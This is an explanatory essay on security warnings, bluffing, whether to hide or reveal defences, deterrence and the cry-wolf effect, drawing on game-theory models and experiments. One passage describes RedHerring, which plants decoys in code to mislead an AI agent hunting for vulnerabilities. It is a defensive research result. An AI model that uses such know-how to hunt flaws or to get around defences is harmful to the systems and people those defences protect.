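Sending warnings worked better than sending none, and sending fewer than theory recommends worked better still. The three schemes with fewer warnings kept the same share of bluffs among them but also withheld some honest warnings, so a computer without a warning might still be monitored. Even so, people who saw no warning attacked more than 96% of the time under every scheme.

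Cutting warnings can therefore increase losses. If the station official issues three-quarters as many alerts, she alerts on 60 days in 100, and 30 of the 40 silent days have no guards. Against a perfectly rational attacker, her expected loss rises from 4 to 6. But if real people attack after 75% of alerts under the original rule, the loss under that rule is 10, and the quieter rule is better if people attack after fewer than two-thirds of its alerts. In the experiment, the uniform cut produced almost the best compliance with warnings but left many trials without one, and players nearly always attacked on those trials. The fitted schemes did better by warning more often on unattractive computers and less often on tempting ones.

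Even so, players attacked after 72% of warnings in the second-round data that Cooney and colleagues used to build their models. A rational attacker who breaks ties as assumed would never have attacked after a warning. On computers that displayed warnings at least 77% of the time, players attacked after 83% of them. Those computers also differed from the others in their rewards and penalties, so the comparison between schemes is better evidence that frequent warnings lose their effect.

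In the 2021 experiments by Cranford and colleagues, deceptive signals likewise reduced attacks, but by less than the theory predicts. *Learning about Cyber Deception through Simulations* (Cranford, Lebiere and colleagues, 2018), an earlier computer simulation, also compared bluffing with purely honest warnings. Simulated attackers who learned from experience ended up attacking a little under half the time when some warnings were bluffs, and mostly 60% to 65% of the time when all were true. This fits the arithmetic of the station, although no human took part in the simulation.

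### What paid volunteers can show

A volunteer who misjudges a warning loses only a few points. He has been told to steal, has no scruples to overcome and has no other use for the trial if he withdraws, so he is probably bolder than someone who risks prison. He also gets a hundred attempts with quick feedback, whereas a suicide bomber gets one. The game gives him exact odds, which no real attacker has, and that uncertainty might make a real attacker more cautious or more reckless.

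The experiments are therefore poor evidence about how many terrorists or burglars would heed an alert. They are better evidence against the assumption that people reliably withdraw when attacking is worth nothing on average, since these players were well placed to work that out. The effect of too many warnings also seems likely to hold outside the experiments, at least for people who see the same warning repeatedly, such as fare dodgers and speeding drivers. Cooney and colleagues call for tests with expert participants and in real settings.

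Newer work only partly answers the question. Cranford, Ou and colleagues (2023) report that uncertainty in processing real-time information can make deceptive signalling less effective, which matters for a defender who isn't sure where her own guards are. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) describes experiments in which people attacked a computer network containing features designed to exploit their psychological biases. Those who met these features got less far into the network and sent a smaller share of their commands towards the real target. The difference in how far they got was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.0495), and the features were more lures and distractions than warnings. In a review passage, *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (2025) still calls the real-world value of such deception against human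 attackers questionable.

### Warnings on hospital records

Hospitals face a similar problem with staff who look up the records of neighbours, relatives or celebrities. In *To Warn or Not to Warn*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019) studied about 10 million record accesses at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. The hospital's software flags suspicious requests, such as those where employee and patient share a surname, but auditors can check only a few of them. The proposed scheme warns some users that their access may be investigated and asks whether they want to continue. Audits take place at the end of the day, so the hospital does not yet know whom it will audit when the warning appears. The scheme relies on the hospital's commitment to audit, at a known rate, users who continue after a warning.

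When the penalty is severe, few audits are needed to deter. For the surname category, the study sets the snooper's gain at 400 and his penalty at 2,000, so a one-in-six chance of an audit is enough to deter him. Auditors who can check 10% of such requests would deter nobody without warnings, but they can warn 60% of users and audit one in six of those who continue.

Warnings also scare off honest staff. Hospital logs showed that 18.6% of users gave up when they saw a warning, and Yan and colleagues count these as legitimate requests lost, since real attacks are extremely rare. Some of these users may have been snoopers whom the warning deterred, but there is no way to tell from the logs. With the lowest assumed penalty per lost request, warnings improved the auditor's expected result by 16% when she could make 30 audits a day and by 77% when she could make 70. With a penalty ten times higher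 and more of the budget held back for repeated requests, the gains were 3% and 62%. If the expected loss from scaring off honest users exceeds the damage from a missed attack, the best policy is to show no warnings.

Those percentages show what would happen if snoopers were perfectly rational. The study used real requests but hypothetical snoopers with assumed payoffs, so it provides little evidence about whether such warnings deter actual staff.

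It does deal with one obvious way round the scheme: withdrawing after a warning and trying again until none appears. The hospital knows who withdrew, and it can set aside 1% to 5% of its audits for people who come back. A railway station usually has no record of who turned back. Under the two-thirds rule, an attacker who could return each morning would wait five days on average for one without an alert, and would then find no guards.

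## When is it better to prepare in secret?

An attacker can gain by waiting for a day without an alert only if he can infer from the lack of an alert that the guards are away. He can't infer this if the official in charge never says when or where her guards are on duty. But guards he doesn't know about can't deter him, so she has to decide which facts about her defences to publish.

### Ten stations

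Suppose there are ten stations of equal value, and guards stop every attack at the station where they stand. One offender lives near each station and will attack there or not at all. All the offenders know how many guards there are. Their payoffs are the same as the attacker's before, so each offender stays home if his chance of being stopped exceeds 50%.

If the official posts three guards in secret, each offender faces a 30% chance of being stopped, expects to gain 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4, and attacks. If the official names the three guarded stations, the offenders there stay at home and the other seven attack. With six guards, secrecy works better. Nobody attacks, because the chance of being stopped is 60% at every station. If the official named the guarded stations, four offenders would learn that theirs were unguarded.

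If there is one attacker who can travel instead of ten local offenders, announcing which stations are protected sends him to an unprotected one, where he is certain to succeed.

| Guards | Their places | Ten local offenders | One mobile attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Hidden | 10 attack, 7 succeed | Attacks, succeeds 70% of the time |
| 3 | Announced | 7 attack, 7 succeed | Attacks an open station, always succeeds |
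| 6 | Hidden | Nobody attacks | Stays at home |
| 6 | Announced | 4 attack, 4 succeed | Attacks an open station, always succeeds |

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), by the economist Edward Lazear, explains when secrecy works better against offenders who don't move elsewhere to avoid the police. If there are too few police to worry drivers everywhere, they should announce where they are so that people slow down at least there. If there are enough, they should keep their locations secret.

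Announcing the three guards does not reduce the number of successful attacks, though. Seven succeed either way, because hidden guards would have stopped the other three. The announcement helps only if a failed attempt also does harm. For example, a speeding driver caught by a hidden officer has already gone past the school too fast. A burglar caught at the door has done little damage, and the police may prefer arresting him to deterring him. In a case study of port security with invented data, Taquechel and Lewis (2016), in *More Options for Quantifying Deterrence and Reducing Critical Infrastructure Risk*, similarly found that publicising or obscuring the investment in security may make no difference to the expected loss if an attacker considers only one target instead of ranking several.

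### Publishing the number and hiding the places

The example assumed that offenders know how many guards there are. Suppose instead that there are six guards, the offenders believe there are three, and the official loses 20 for each successful attack. If she keeps everything secret, all ten offenders attack and four succeed, so she loses 80. If she publishes everything, only the four offenders at unguarded stations attack, but all of them succeed, so she also loses 80. If she publishes the number of guards but hides their locations, nobody attacks and she loses nothing. Against the mobile attacker, she would lose 8 on average under full secrecy, 20 under full disclosure, and nothing if she published only the number.

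A weaker defender can use a version of the same method. With three guards, she can announce that they will be at three of five named stations, without saying which three. The chance of being stopped at each of the five is 60%, so the offenders there stay at home. Only the five offenders at the other stations attack, so five attacks succeed instead of seven. This works only against offenders who don't switch stations, because a mobile attacker would go to a station she hadn't named.

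Publishing the number of guards backfires if attackers already rate the defences highly enough to stay away. Suppose they put a 70% chance on six guards and a 30% chance on three. They expect 5.1 guards, which gives them a 51% chance of being stopped, so they don't attack. An official who always published the number would gain nothing when she had six guards, and all ten attackers would attack when she had three. If the attackers instead thought the two numbers equally likely, they would expect 4.5 guards and attack if she kept the number secret. Publishing would then save her 80 whenever she had six guards and make no difference when she had three.

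The attacker must also have some reason to believe the stated number of guards. An official could show six guards to the press in the morning and send them out unseen in the afternoon, which would prove how many there are without revealing where they go.

A defender can also tell an attacker that traps may exist but keep their locations secret. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) tests this in computer security with RedHerring, a defence that plants decoys in a program's code to waste the effort of an AI agent searching for real flaws. In one experiment, an agent told that the code might contain decoys still confirmed 37.2% fewer real flaws than an agent given the same notice but searching code without decoys. About 30% of the text it generated concerned the decoys. The notice also reduced the number of real flaws found in code without decoys. An attacker who suspects a trap either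 spends time checking or passes over things that are real. The experiment used a single AI model, which did not face arrest, so it shows that such a notice can waste an attacker's effort but not that it can deter him.

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) suggests that a network defender who can't keep everything secret can choose what leaks, for instance by leaving traces in system settings or staging security lapses. The defender can then shape what the attacker believes. This goes further than concealing locations because the belief may be false, and as with any bluff, the attacker may see through it.

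### The case for a public plan

There is nevertheless a well-known argument for publishing the places too. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) studies a defender who divides her resources among several sites before an attacker chooses one. She doesn't know how he ranks the sites, but he can see how she has protected them. The paper finds that she would rather make her allocation public than keep it secret.

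Bier (2005), in an earlier summary also called *Choosing What to Protect*, explains why publicity can't hurt the defender under the model's assumptions, and may help her. A defender who publishes her plan can still pick the one she would have picked in secret, or a different one if it would steer the attacker somewhere less harmful.

In a simplified example with known payoffs, an attacker gains 10 from a successful attack on a terminus, 7.5 from one on a branch station, and loses nothing if he fails. A successful attack costs the defender 40 at the terminus and 10 at the branch station. She sets the chance of stopping an attack at each station, and the two chances can total at most 60%. If she publishes a split of 41% for the terminus and 19% for the branch station, the attacker expects to gain 0.59 × 10 = 5.9 at the terminus and 0.81 × 7.5 ≈ 6.1 at the branch station. He therefore attacks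 the branch station, and her expected loss is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

If she hides the split, she can't steer him in this way. If he were certain to attack the branch station, she would move all her protection there, and he would anticipate that and attack the terminus. In equilibrium she puts 40 points on the terminus and 20 on the branch, and he attacks the terminus one time in five. Her expected loss is 0.2 × 0.6 × 40 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 11.2, about 3 more than if she revealed the split.

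At the ten stations, by contrast, announcing the guards' locations sent the mobile attacker to an unguarded station. The results differ because the defender in Bier's model can divide protection as finely as they like, with each extra dollar buying a little less safety than the last, whereas a guard stands in one place. Bier illustrates this with air marshals. If a marshal could be divided, it might well be best to put a fraction of one on every flight. Since he can't be, keeping his flight secret seems to make him a better deterrent. Hiding six guards among ten stations has much the same effect as dividing them, because each station in effect gets six-tenths of a guard.

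Bier mentions two further exceptions. A defender who has wasted her money on trivial sites would rather keep that secret. If there were enough marshals for every flight, letting passengers see the marshals' guns might deter attackers better than hiding them.

Publicity can also improve defences, because outsiders may notice mistakes. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) summarises work by Shapiro and Siegel, who find that the effect of disclosure depends on how likely attackers are to already know the facts and on whether the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses. A transport authority might learn more from publishing its evacuation plan than an army would from publishing a map of its minefields, since outsiders can tell the army little about them.

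### What the guards give away

In Bier's model the attacker learns nothing from the defences except how strong they are. In practice, he may also infer from extra guards that a site has a weakness. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studied a defender who must protect her sites before a terrorist chooses one, and who alone knows how vulnerable they are. Spending more on a weak site reduces the damage from an attack there, but may also reveal the weakness.

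Suppose a museum's alarm may be faulty. An attack on the museum succeeds 40% of the time if the alarm works and 80% if it doesn't, and the attacker thinks there is a 20% chance that it's faulty. He therefore expects to succeed 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48% of the time. His chance at an equally valuable gallery is 50%, so he chooses the gallery. The museum then discovers that its alarm is faulty and posts extra guards, who cut his chance there from 80% to 60%. If the museum would add guards only because of a fault, he can infer the fault from seeing them. He switches to the museum, and his chance of success rises from 50% to 60%.

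Powell found that secrecy generally matters more than protecting weaker sites when those sites are no easier to improve than stronger ones. The defender then allocates her resources the same way however vulnerable the sites are, which is a pooling equilibrium. If weaker sites are easier to improve, protecting them may matter more than secrecy. In the example, guards who cut the attacker's chance of success at the museum from 80% to 40% would reveal the fault, but the museum would no longer attract the attacker.

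Visible protection can also show an attacker what is worth attacking. Bier gives the example of a hacker who wants a company's secrets but doesn't know which machine holds them. If one machine is far better protected than the rest, he can infer that it's the one. The company can hide the protection or set up *honeypots*, worthless machines that look valuable. Similarly, a terrorist who wants to destroy whatever the government values most may judge that by what it guards. But seeing police at an airport doesn't reveal its importance to someone who already knows it matters.

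Zhuang and Bier (2010), in *Reasons for Secrecy and Deception in Homeland‐Security Resource Allocation*, bring together explanations of this kind from earlier game-theoretic work. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, report that two of them had earlier modelled a single encounter. In that model, the defender could do strictly better with secrecy or deception when she had private information, such as how well her defences worked. The attacker's private information did not change the defender's preference for the truth.

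The later model lets the two sides meet repeatedly. In each period the defender pays for either short-term measures, such as police patrols, or lasting ones, then tells the truth about her choice, says nothing or lies. Telling the truth is free, secrecy costs 1 and lying costs 2. In one case with two periods, the target is worth 20 and an attack costs the attacker 4. Attacks succeed a third of the time against weak patrols and a fifth of the time against strong ones, and the attacker initially thinks there is a 90% chance that the patrols are weak. A weak defender truthfully announces patrols, while a strong one says nothing. The attacker attacks either type in the first period, but by the second he has learned which type he faces, and he doesn't attack the strong one again.

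Here the defender uses secrecy as a costly signal to reveal her type, not to hide guards. The signal is fragile because a weak defender seems to have good reason to copy it. On the same figures, if she stayed silent and fooled the attacker, she would lose 1 but save about 6 in the second period. When the loss from an attack is 6 instead of 4, the weak defender in the model copies the silence one time in three.

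Deception appeared in the model when the attacker didn't know the defender's costs. A defender who found patrols expensive built lasting defences and claimed to have patrols, which the attacker feared more. But secrecy and lies helped her only when the cost of attacking was in a middle range, because the attacker always attacked if the cost was low and never did if it was high. Zhuang and colleagues found such cases rare and hard to produce, even though real defenders often keep secrets. They suspect that it is unrealistic for their model to assume that the players are fully rational and know the rules. They also suggest extending the model to a defender who discloses her total investment but not how she divided it, the policy that worked best at the ten stations.

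### Hidden patrols catch people

Secrecy can help a defender even if it deters nobody. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a police station that covers three districts and is equally likely to have one patrol or two. An offender who attacks an unguarded district gains 12 in A or B and 2 in C, and the police lose the same amount. If the district is guarded, neither side gains or loses anything.

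Suppose the police reveal how many patrols they have, and the offender learns how they divide them among the targets. A station with two patrols then covers A and B seven-eighths of the time each and C a quarter of the time, and its expected loss is 1.5. If it instead puts one patrol in plain clothes, the offender sees a single patrol and can't tell whether the station has one or two. He expects to gain 3 by attacking A or B, so he attacks one of them. The station with two patrols has covered both completely and loses nothing. A station with one patrol loses 6 whether or not the police reveal the number.

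The plain-clothes patrol lowers the loss by leading the offender to attempt an attack that fails. Guo and colleagues prove that, in a zero-sum game, this kind of secrecy is always at least as good for the defender as publishing her strategy. In other games, publishing can be better. If the police gained 8 from catching an offender in district C, publishing their strategy would draw him there and bring them 0.5 on average, compared with 0 from secrecy. They conclude that many real security problems are close enough to zero-sum to justify plain-clothes police.

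A hidden defence loses its surprise, however, once attackers learn about it. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) compares such a defence to a covered pit. The first attackers fall in, but later ones hear about it and test the path with a heavy roller, so the defender has to dig somewhere else. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2018) lists other ways to adapt, including switching targets or tactics, hiding from the defences, attacking them directly and putting up with their effects. Secrecy delays this adaptation until someone discovers the defence, whereas a public announcement starts it at once. A defender who expects a single attack therefore has more reason for secrecy than one who faces repeated attacks from the same adversary.

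### Pirates and a queen

All these models assume that the attacker draws the right conclusion from what he sees or hears. Hunt, Guney and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Disclosure of Defensive Posture*, with 975 people in the attacker's role. Richter (2025) describes the set-up in a university news report, *New study provides insights for counterterrorism management*. Each participant played a pirate who wanted to steal treasure from one of two beaches on an island defended by a queen. In every round, the pirate read an official statement, which he knew might be a lie, about where the queen had placed her defences. He then reported where he thought the defences were and chose to attack one beach or neither. Participants could earn money based on their performance.

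The queen's statements influenced the attackers. They were more likely to attack a beach they believed was unprotected, and more likely to give up when they believed both beaches were defended, even if that belief was false. But they also reasoned about what the queen wanted. When they knew she valued one beach much more than the other, they believed more strongly that the more valuable beach was defended, even after she had announced that only the other one was.

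An announcement is therefore likely to work best when it matches what attackers already expect. The official who wanted to send her attacker to the branch station by advertising guards at the terminus would probably convince him easily. An official who truthfully announced extra guards at a minor site would meet more suspicion. The experiment also gives some support to preparing secretly at minor sites, because attackers may assume that major sites have defences they lack. As in the earlier experiments with warnings, though, the volunteers had little at stake.

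### Trackers in parked cars

Car theft provides evidence from real offenders. Lojack is a small radio transmitter that owners hide in a car so that the police can find the car if someone steals it. Nothing on the outside shows that a car has one. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, compared thefts across American cities as the device came into use.

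Car thefts fell sharply where Lojack was available, while rates of other crimes barely changed. As with the station policy, thieves know roughly how many cars have trackers but not which ones, so they have to treat every car as a risk. A visible steering lock, by contrast, may shift the theft to a neighbour's car, since a thief who sees the lock can take the next car instead.

Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas one more tracker brought society benefits worth fifteen times its cost, but that buyers received less than a tenth of those benefits. People will therefore buy too little hidden protection of this sort unless insurers or governments encourage it. The evidence is good but not experimental. Lojack did not enter cities at random, so something else might explain part of the fall in car theft, although a general drop in crime would have reduced other offences too.

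Unlike most defences against terrorism, car trackers can also deter without an official announcement. Car thieves steal often, get caught and talk to one another, so they can learn roughly how common trackers are. Someone planning a single bombing has no such experience, so an official who relies on hidden guards to deter him would have to tell him that they exist.

### Alerts that only the adversary should notice

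An official may want to influence an adversary without frightening anyone else. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, reconstructed one such attempt. In October 1969 President Richard Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces. He hoped the Soviet Union, fearing what he might do, would press North Vietnam for concessions in the war. Strategic Air Command put more bombers on ground alert, and late in the month it sent B-52s with nuclear weapons on patrols over the Arctic. The planners wanted measures that Soviet intelligence would notice but the American public would not.

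Nixon and Kissinger kept the 1969 nuclear alert secret from the American public, but Sagan and Suri found no sign that it achieved its purpose in Vietnam. One difficulty was that Washington did not explain the bomber flights to Soviet leaders, who could have linked the alert to their tense border dispute with China. Many of the American commanders who carried out the orders did not know the reason for them either. The flights also carried some risk of an accident with nuclear weapons.

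Secrecy also limited the kind of signal Nixon could send. In Fearon's terms, he sank some costs but did not tie his hands. Voters did not know about the alert, so they could not punish him for ending it without results, and Soviet leaders had no reason to think he had staked his reputation on it. A public alert would have put more pressure on him to follow through, but that may not have been an advantage in a nuclear confrontation.

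States can try this because their adversaries have radio intercepts and spies. A lone attacker mostly knows what he reads in the newspapers and what he sees when he visits the target. To reach him without alarming the public, an official has to rely on things the attacker would notice but most passengers would not, perhaps a second camera over a side door.

A message meant for the public can also reach the adversary. *Private Strength and Public Signals* (Boudreau and Roy, 2025) models two countries in a territorial dispute that can add to their forces by recruiting. Potential recruits care how strong the army is, so recruiting involves disclosing its strength, which the other country may also learn.

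Whether disclosure is wise depends on what the adversary could do with the information. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, the Confederate general Simon Buckner let a Union colonel, John Wilder, inspect the army surrounding his garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. Wilder saw that he was badly outnumbered and surrendered. The tour was safe for Buckner because nothing Wilder saw would have helped him escape. If Buckner's force had been weaker, the tour would have shown Wilder where to break through its line.

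*Conceal or Reveal?* (Brendan Green and Austin Long, 2020) examines the choice between revealing and concealing secret military capabilities in peacetime. Revealing a capability can influence an adversary but, as with cyber weapons, may also help him counter it. The decision depends on how well he could respond and whether the state has an alternative if he does. By that reasoning, an official loses little by publicising concrete barriers, because they stop a lorry even if the driver knows about them. Publicly mentioning an informer is riskier because she would lose him as a source and may not have another.

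## What happens when the attacker waits for the alert to end?

Guards and informers can stay hidden for years, but a public alert usually ends after a while, and the attacker can read the notice that ends it. If he has no fixed date in mind, he can wait until then to attack.

The attacker from the earlier examples expects to gain 4 under ordinary security, which stops 30% of attacks, and to lose 1 during an alert, which raises the figure to 55%. Suppose that in each week of waiting the police have a 10% chance of finding him, which he counts as a loss of 10, the same as a failed attack. If the alert lasts one week, waiting is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 to him. Waiting is worth about 1.3 if the alert lasts two weeks, 0.2 if it lasts three, and −0.8 if it lasts four. He therefore waits if he expects the alert to last three weeks or less, and drops the plan if he expects it to last longer.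 If he doesn't know how long it will last, he gives up when he thinks the chance of its ending in any given week is below about 28%.

A weaker alert may not make the attacker wait. If it raises the chance of stopping him only to 45%, he expects to gain 1 by attacking at once. He would still rather wait out a two-week alert, but if he expects it to last three weeks or more, he attacks while it is in force.

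### Why success looks like a false alarm

If an alert makes an attacker wait, it ends without an attack, just as a mistaken alert does. To people outside the intelligence services, the two look the same.

American officials warned of terrorism before the Independence Day holiday in July 2015, and no attack came. In an opinion piece for CNN, Peter Bergen accused the government of crying wolf. He wrote that it had no specific intelligence and that the warnings had cost businesses and local governments money while spreading the fear that terrorists want. Maxwell (2015), in *Chicken Little or Attacking Terrorist Strategy?*, replied that extra vigilance might have led attackers to scrap their plans. He used the term "paradox of deterrence" for the way critics fault the government both when it fails to warn of an attack and when it warns of one that never comes. Maxwell goes too far when he credits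 the government with the quiet holiday. Most holidays pass quietly with or without a warning, so this one is poor evidence for either his view or Bergen's.

How poor depends on how often warnings deter. Suppose the public thinks there is an 80% chance that its warning system is good, meaning that 70% of its warnings concern real threats, and a 20% chance that it is poor, in which case only 20% do. People who assume that every real threat leads to an attack expect 30% of a good system's warnings to go unfulfilled and 80% of a poor system's. After one unfulfilled warning, their trust, meaning the chance they give to the system being good, falls to

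(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 60%.

Now suppose people know that attackers call off 70% of real plots after a warning. They expect 79% of a good system's warnings to pass without an attack (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), and 94% of a poor system's (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7). Because these figures are close, people learn little from one more quiet week about whether the system is good.

| Unfulfilled warnings in a row | Trust if people think every real threat leads to an attack | Trust if they know that attackers call off 70% of real plots |
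|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 60% | 77% |
| 2 | 36% | 74% |
| 3 | 17% | 70% |

The first group's mistake gets worse as the warning system becomes more accurate. If 90% of a good system's warnings concerned real threats, people who ignored deterrence would expect nearly all of them to end in an attack, and three alerts without an attack would cut their trust to below 1%.

Explaining deterrence to the public doesn't fully solve the problem, because officials running a poor system can use the same explanation as an excuse. If warnings always deterred attacks, good and poor systems would have identical records, and trust would stay at 80% however bad the system was. People would then need other evidence to tell them apart, such as arrests, seized weapons or intelligence that officials release later.

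Trust also doesn't guarantee that people respond. After three unfulfilled warnings, someone who ignores deterrence puts the chance that the next warning will end in an attack at 29%. Someone who understands deterrence thinks there is a 55% chance that the threat is real but only a 17% chance of an attack, because she expects most plotters to call off their plans. She trusts the officials more but has less reason to change what she does. If many people reason like this and stop being watchful, attackers will have less reason to call off their attacks.

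Some unfulfilled warnings really are false alarms, and officials can do more about those. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, modelled an authority that orders evacuations and a person who decides whether to obey without knowing if the danger is real. They found benefits in announcing drills as drills, and their results suggest that detecting threats more accurately can prevent large losses from the cry-wolf effect. An announced drill gives people practice without reducing their trust in warnings. Officials can't label a deterred attack in the same way, because they may not know that they deterred it.

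### Guards who don't keep to the alert's timetable

A waiting attacker also complicates the placing of guards. Pinker (2007) modelled how a government should combine guards with private warnings to security forces and public warnings to everyone when it is unsure where and when an attack will come. He also modelled how terrorists might respond to the public warnings, and found that their response changes how well those warnings work. *A Mathematical Analysis of Short-term Responses to Threats of Terrorism* (Pinker, 2009) likewise found the interaction between warnings and guards "complex and significant".

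In a small example, an attacker must act in one of two weeks and risks nothing by waiting. Ordinary security stops 30% of attacks. An alert in the first week makes passengers and staff more watchful, which raises that share by 15 percentage points while the alert lasts. The official has enough guards for only one of the two weeks, and they raise the share by 30 points in that week. She loses 20 if an attack succeeds.

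| Policy | Chance of stopping him in week 1 | Chance in week 2 | What he does | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards in a random week, no alert | 45% | 45% | Attacks in either week | 11 |
| Alert in week 1, no guards | 45% | 30% | Waits, then attacks | 14 |
| Alert and guards in week 1 | 75% | 30% | Waits, then attacks | 14 |
| Alert in week 1, guards always in week 2 | 45% | 60% | Attacks during the alert | 11 |
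| Alert in week 1, guards in week 2 three times in four, at random | 52.5% | 52.5% | Stays at home | 0 |

The natural policy of sending guards out with the alert and home when it ends does no better than an alert without guards, because the attacker skips the week they are on duty. The last policy deters him because no week gives him a good chance, although neither the guards nor the alert alone would have deterred him. As at the ten stations, he has to know roughly how many guards there are but not when they are on duty.

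A private warning would avoid the delay. If the attacker plans to strike in the first week and staff alone can provide the extra vigilance, he arrives expecting ordinary security and faces a 75% chance of being stopped. Her expected loss is then 5, lower than under most of the public policies in the table, but she has to know which week he has chosen.

### Long alerts without incompetence

Bakshi and Pinker (2018), in *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations*, model a game between a defender, who issues warnings, and a terrorist, who may defer his attack when the public is alert. A warning that protects people now by deferring an attack can make later warnings less effective, because the public can mistake the deferred attack for a false alarm and respond less the next time.

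They find that the prospect of false alarms can lead either to long stretches of sustained warning or to more attacks at lower warning levels, even if officials are competent and don't use the alerts for political ends. The earlier arithmetic explains both outcomes. An official who suspects that a plotter is waiting has good reason to extend the alert, since ending it would bring on the attack. An official who saves strong warnings for the worst weeks, to protect public trust, leaves the plotter more weeks at a lower level in which to strike. An alert that lasts for months is therefore not enough, by itself, to show that officials are protecting themselves from blame.

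Bakshi and Pinker also recommend setting warnings and guards separately. The two-week example gives one reason. Another is that warnings use up public trust, while guards use up money and staff. An official can lower the alert when the public is tired of it and keep the guards in place, or keep the alert and send the guards elsewhere.

Two of their results are surprising. Attacks can become less frequent when the terrorist is more ready to attack, and the defender can issue more warnings when each one costs more. The first could happen if the greater threat makes it worthwhile to keep the public on guard for longer. One possible explanation for the second is that an attacker who knows warnings are expensive expects fewer of them and grows bolder, so more of the warnings officials issue come true. The public then keeps listening, and officials have more occasions when a warning is worth issuing.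 These effects can occur in the model but don't have to, so they don't justify deliberately making alerts more expensive.

A public warning can help the defender even in a zero-sum game, which the paper lists among its keywords, because it can improve the defences. Xu and colleagues found that signals are no use to a defender when one side's gain is the other's loss, but in their model the attacker only learned about guards whose positions were already fixed. If watchful passengers raise the chance of stopping an attack from 30% to 45%, the attacker's expected gain falls by 3, and the defender's expected loss falls by the same amount. The money spent on the alert fits a zero-sum game only if the attacker counts the disruption as his own gain, which is plausible for a terrorist who wants to disrupt and less so for a burglar.

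### When delay keeps an expert honest

So far, the person who issues the warning has also borne the losses it causes. Often, though, one person warns and another has to act, as when a security chief advises a station manager. The chief will be blamed for an attack, while the manager loses the day's revenue if he closes the station. The chief is therefore tempted to make weak evidence sound strong.

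Kolb and Conitzer (2020), in *Crying about a strategic wolf*, model this problem as repeated cheap talk. In each period an expert privately receives an unreliable indication of whether an attack is feasible and decides what to tell a decision-maker. She wants the decision-maker to act now but also to believe her later. The adversary can damage her credibility by delaying the attack.

Kolb and Conitzer find that when the adversary delays an attack, both the expert and the decision-maker can end up better off than if he never delayed. Delay adds to warning fatigue, but it also makes the expert less tempted to exaggerate, because she has to avoid too many false alarms.

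Suppose the manager stops listening after a fourth unfulfilled warning in a year, so the chief can issue only three that go unfulfilled. She receives strong evidence of a threat four times, and half of those threats are real. If attackers ignore warnings, two of her four honest warnings go unfulfilled, and she can still risk one on a weak rumour. If attackers put off half of the real attacks, three honest warnings go unfulfilled, so she keeps quiet about the rumour. Delay has then curbed exaggeration, and the manager knows that her warnings rest on strong evidence. But if attackers put off every attack, all four honest warnings would go unfulfilled and the manager would stop listening, so delay now suppresses honest warnings too.

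Kolb and Conitzer also find that both sides sometimes benefit from the expert's *ability* to exaggerate, since it can lead to more defensive action and more delay by the adversary. This resembles the bluffs in the guard games, except that the expert has not committed to any rule. Her concern for her future credibility partly substitutes for the commitment in those games.

In both models, an attacker who delays makes the audience less responsive to warnings. The models differ on whether this is wholly bad, largely because they start from different problems. Bakshi and Pinker study a defender who has to manage the public's response over time, and the waiting attacker makes that harder. Kolb and Conitzer study an expert and a decision-maker who want different things, so a penalty for exaggeration can help them. Which model fits a real agency depends on whether the agency would warn too much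 without such a penalty.

In ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, found people reluctant to warn of unlikely but large-scale risks. They expected others to think them alarmist, and to blame them for wasting resources, if nothing happened. An expert with those fears already warns too little, and an attacker who makes her look wrong by waiting for the alert to end will push her further towards silence. The studies covered natural, technological and financial risks, so they are only indirect evidence about intelligence officers, who may fear the inquiry after a missed attack much more than blame for a false alarm.

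*Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* (2023) models the fable as a game with a similar difficulty. Each day, the wolf chooses whether to attack. The child cries out involuntarily if the wolf attacks and otherwise chooses whether to raise a false alarm. The town can't tell the two cries apart. The wolf gains a lot if nobody comes and loses a lot if the town runs to the rescue, and the game ends once he attacks. He therefore has a strong incentive to attack on a day when the town has stopped responding to cries.

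### Provoking alerts on purpose

An attacker can wear out the public with less effort and risk by spreading a false story than by delaying a real plot, which the police may discover while he waits.

In October 2005, New York announced a threat to its subway, and police scaled back their extra security four days later. Baltimore closed the Harbor Tunnel and the Fort McHenry Tunnel that month after another warning. Officials in both cities said it was best to err on the side of caution. In the Washington Examiner's *Terrorist Feint*, Daveed Gartenstein-Ross and Jeffrey Panehal argue that captured terrorists feed interrogators false plots because of such caution. They quote Jack Cloonan, an FBI agent for 25 years, who said that captives can build a story that "sounds reasonable with all the specificity in the world" and send investigators after false leads.

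By their account, a false alert costs money, spreads fear and eventually weakens the public's response. Extra patrols on New York's subways and buses after the London bombings of July 2005 cost about $1.9 million a week, not counting passengers' lost time. A false alert also lets terrorists who are planning a real attack watch the police at their most vigilant and look for gaps. This danger is greatest when every alert puts the same guards in the same places, which is another reason to vary deployments.

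The commentary is weaker on motive. Cloonan has experience of interrogation, but a prisoner may also invent a plot to win better treatment rather than to tire the public. The 2005 alerts show that an uncorroborated story from overseas can set off an expensive public response, but not that anyone planned it that way.

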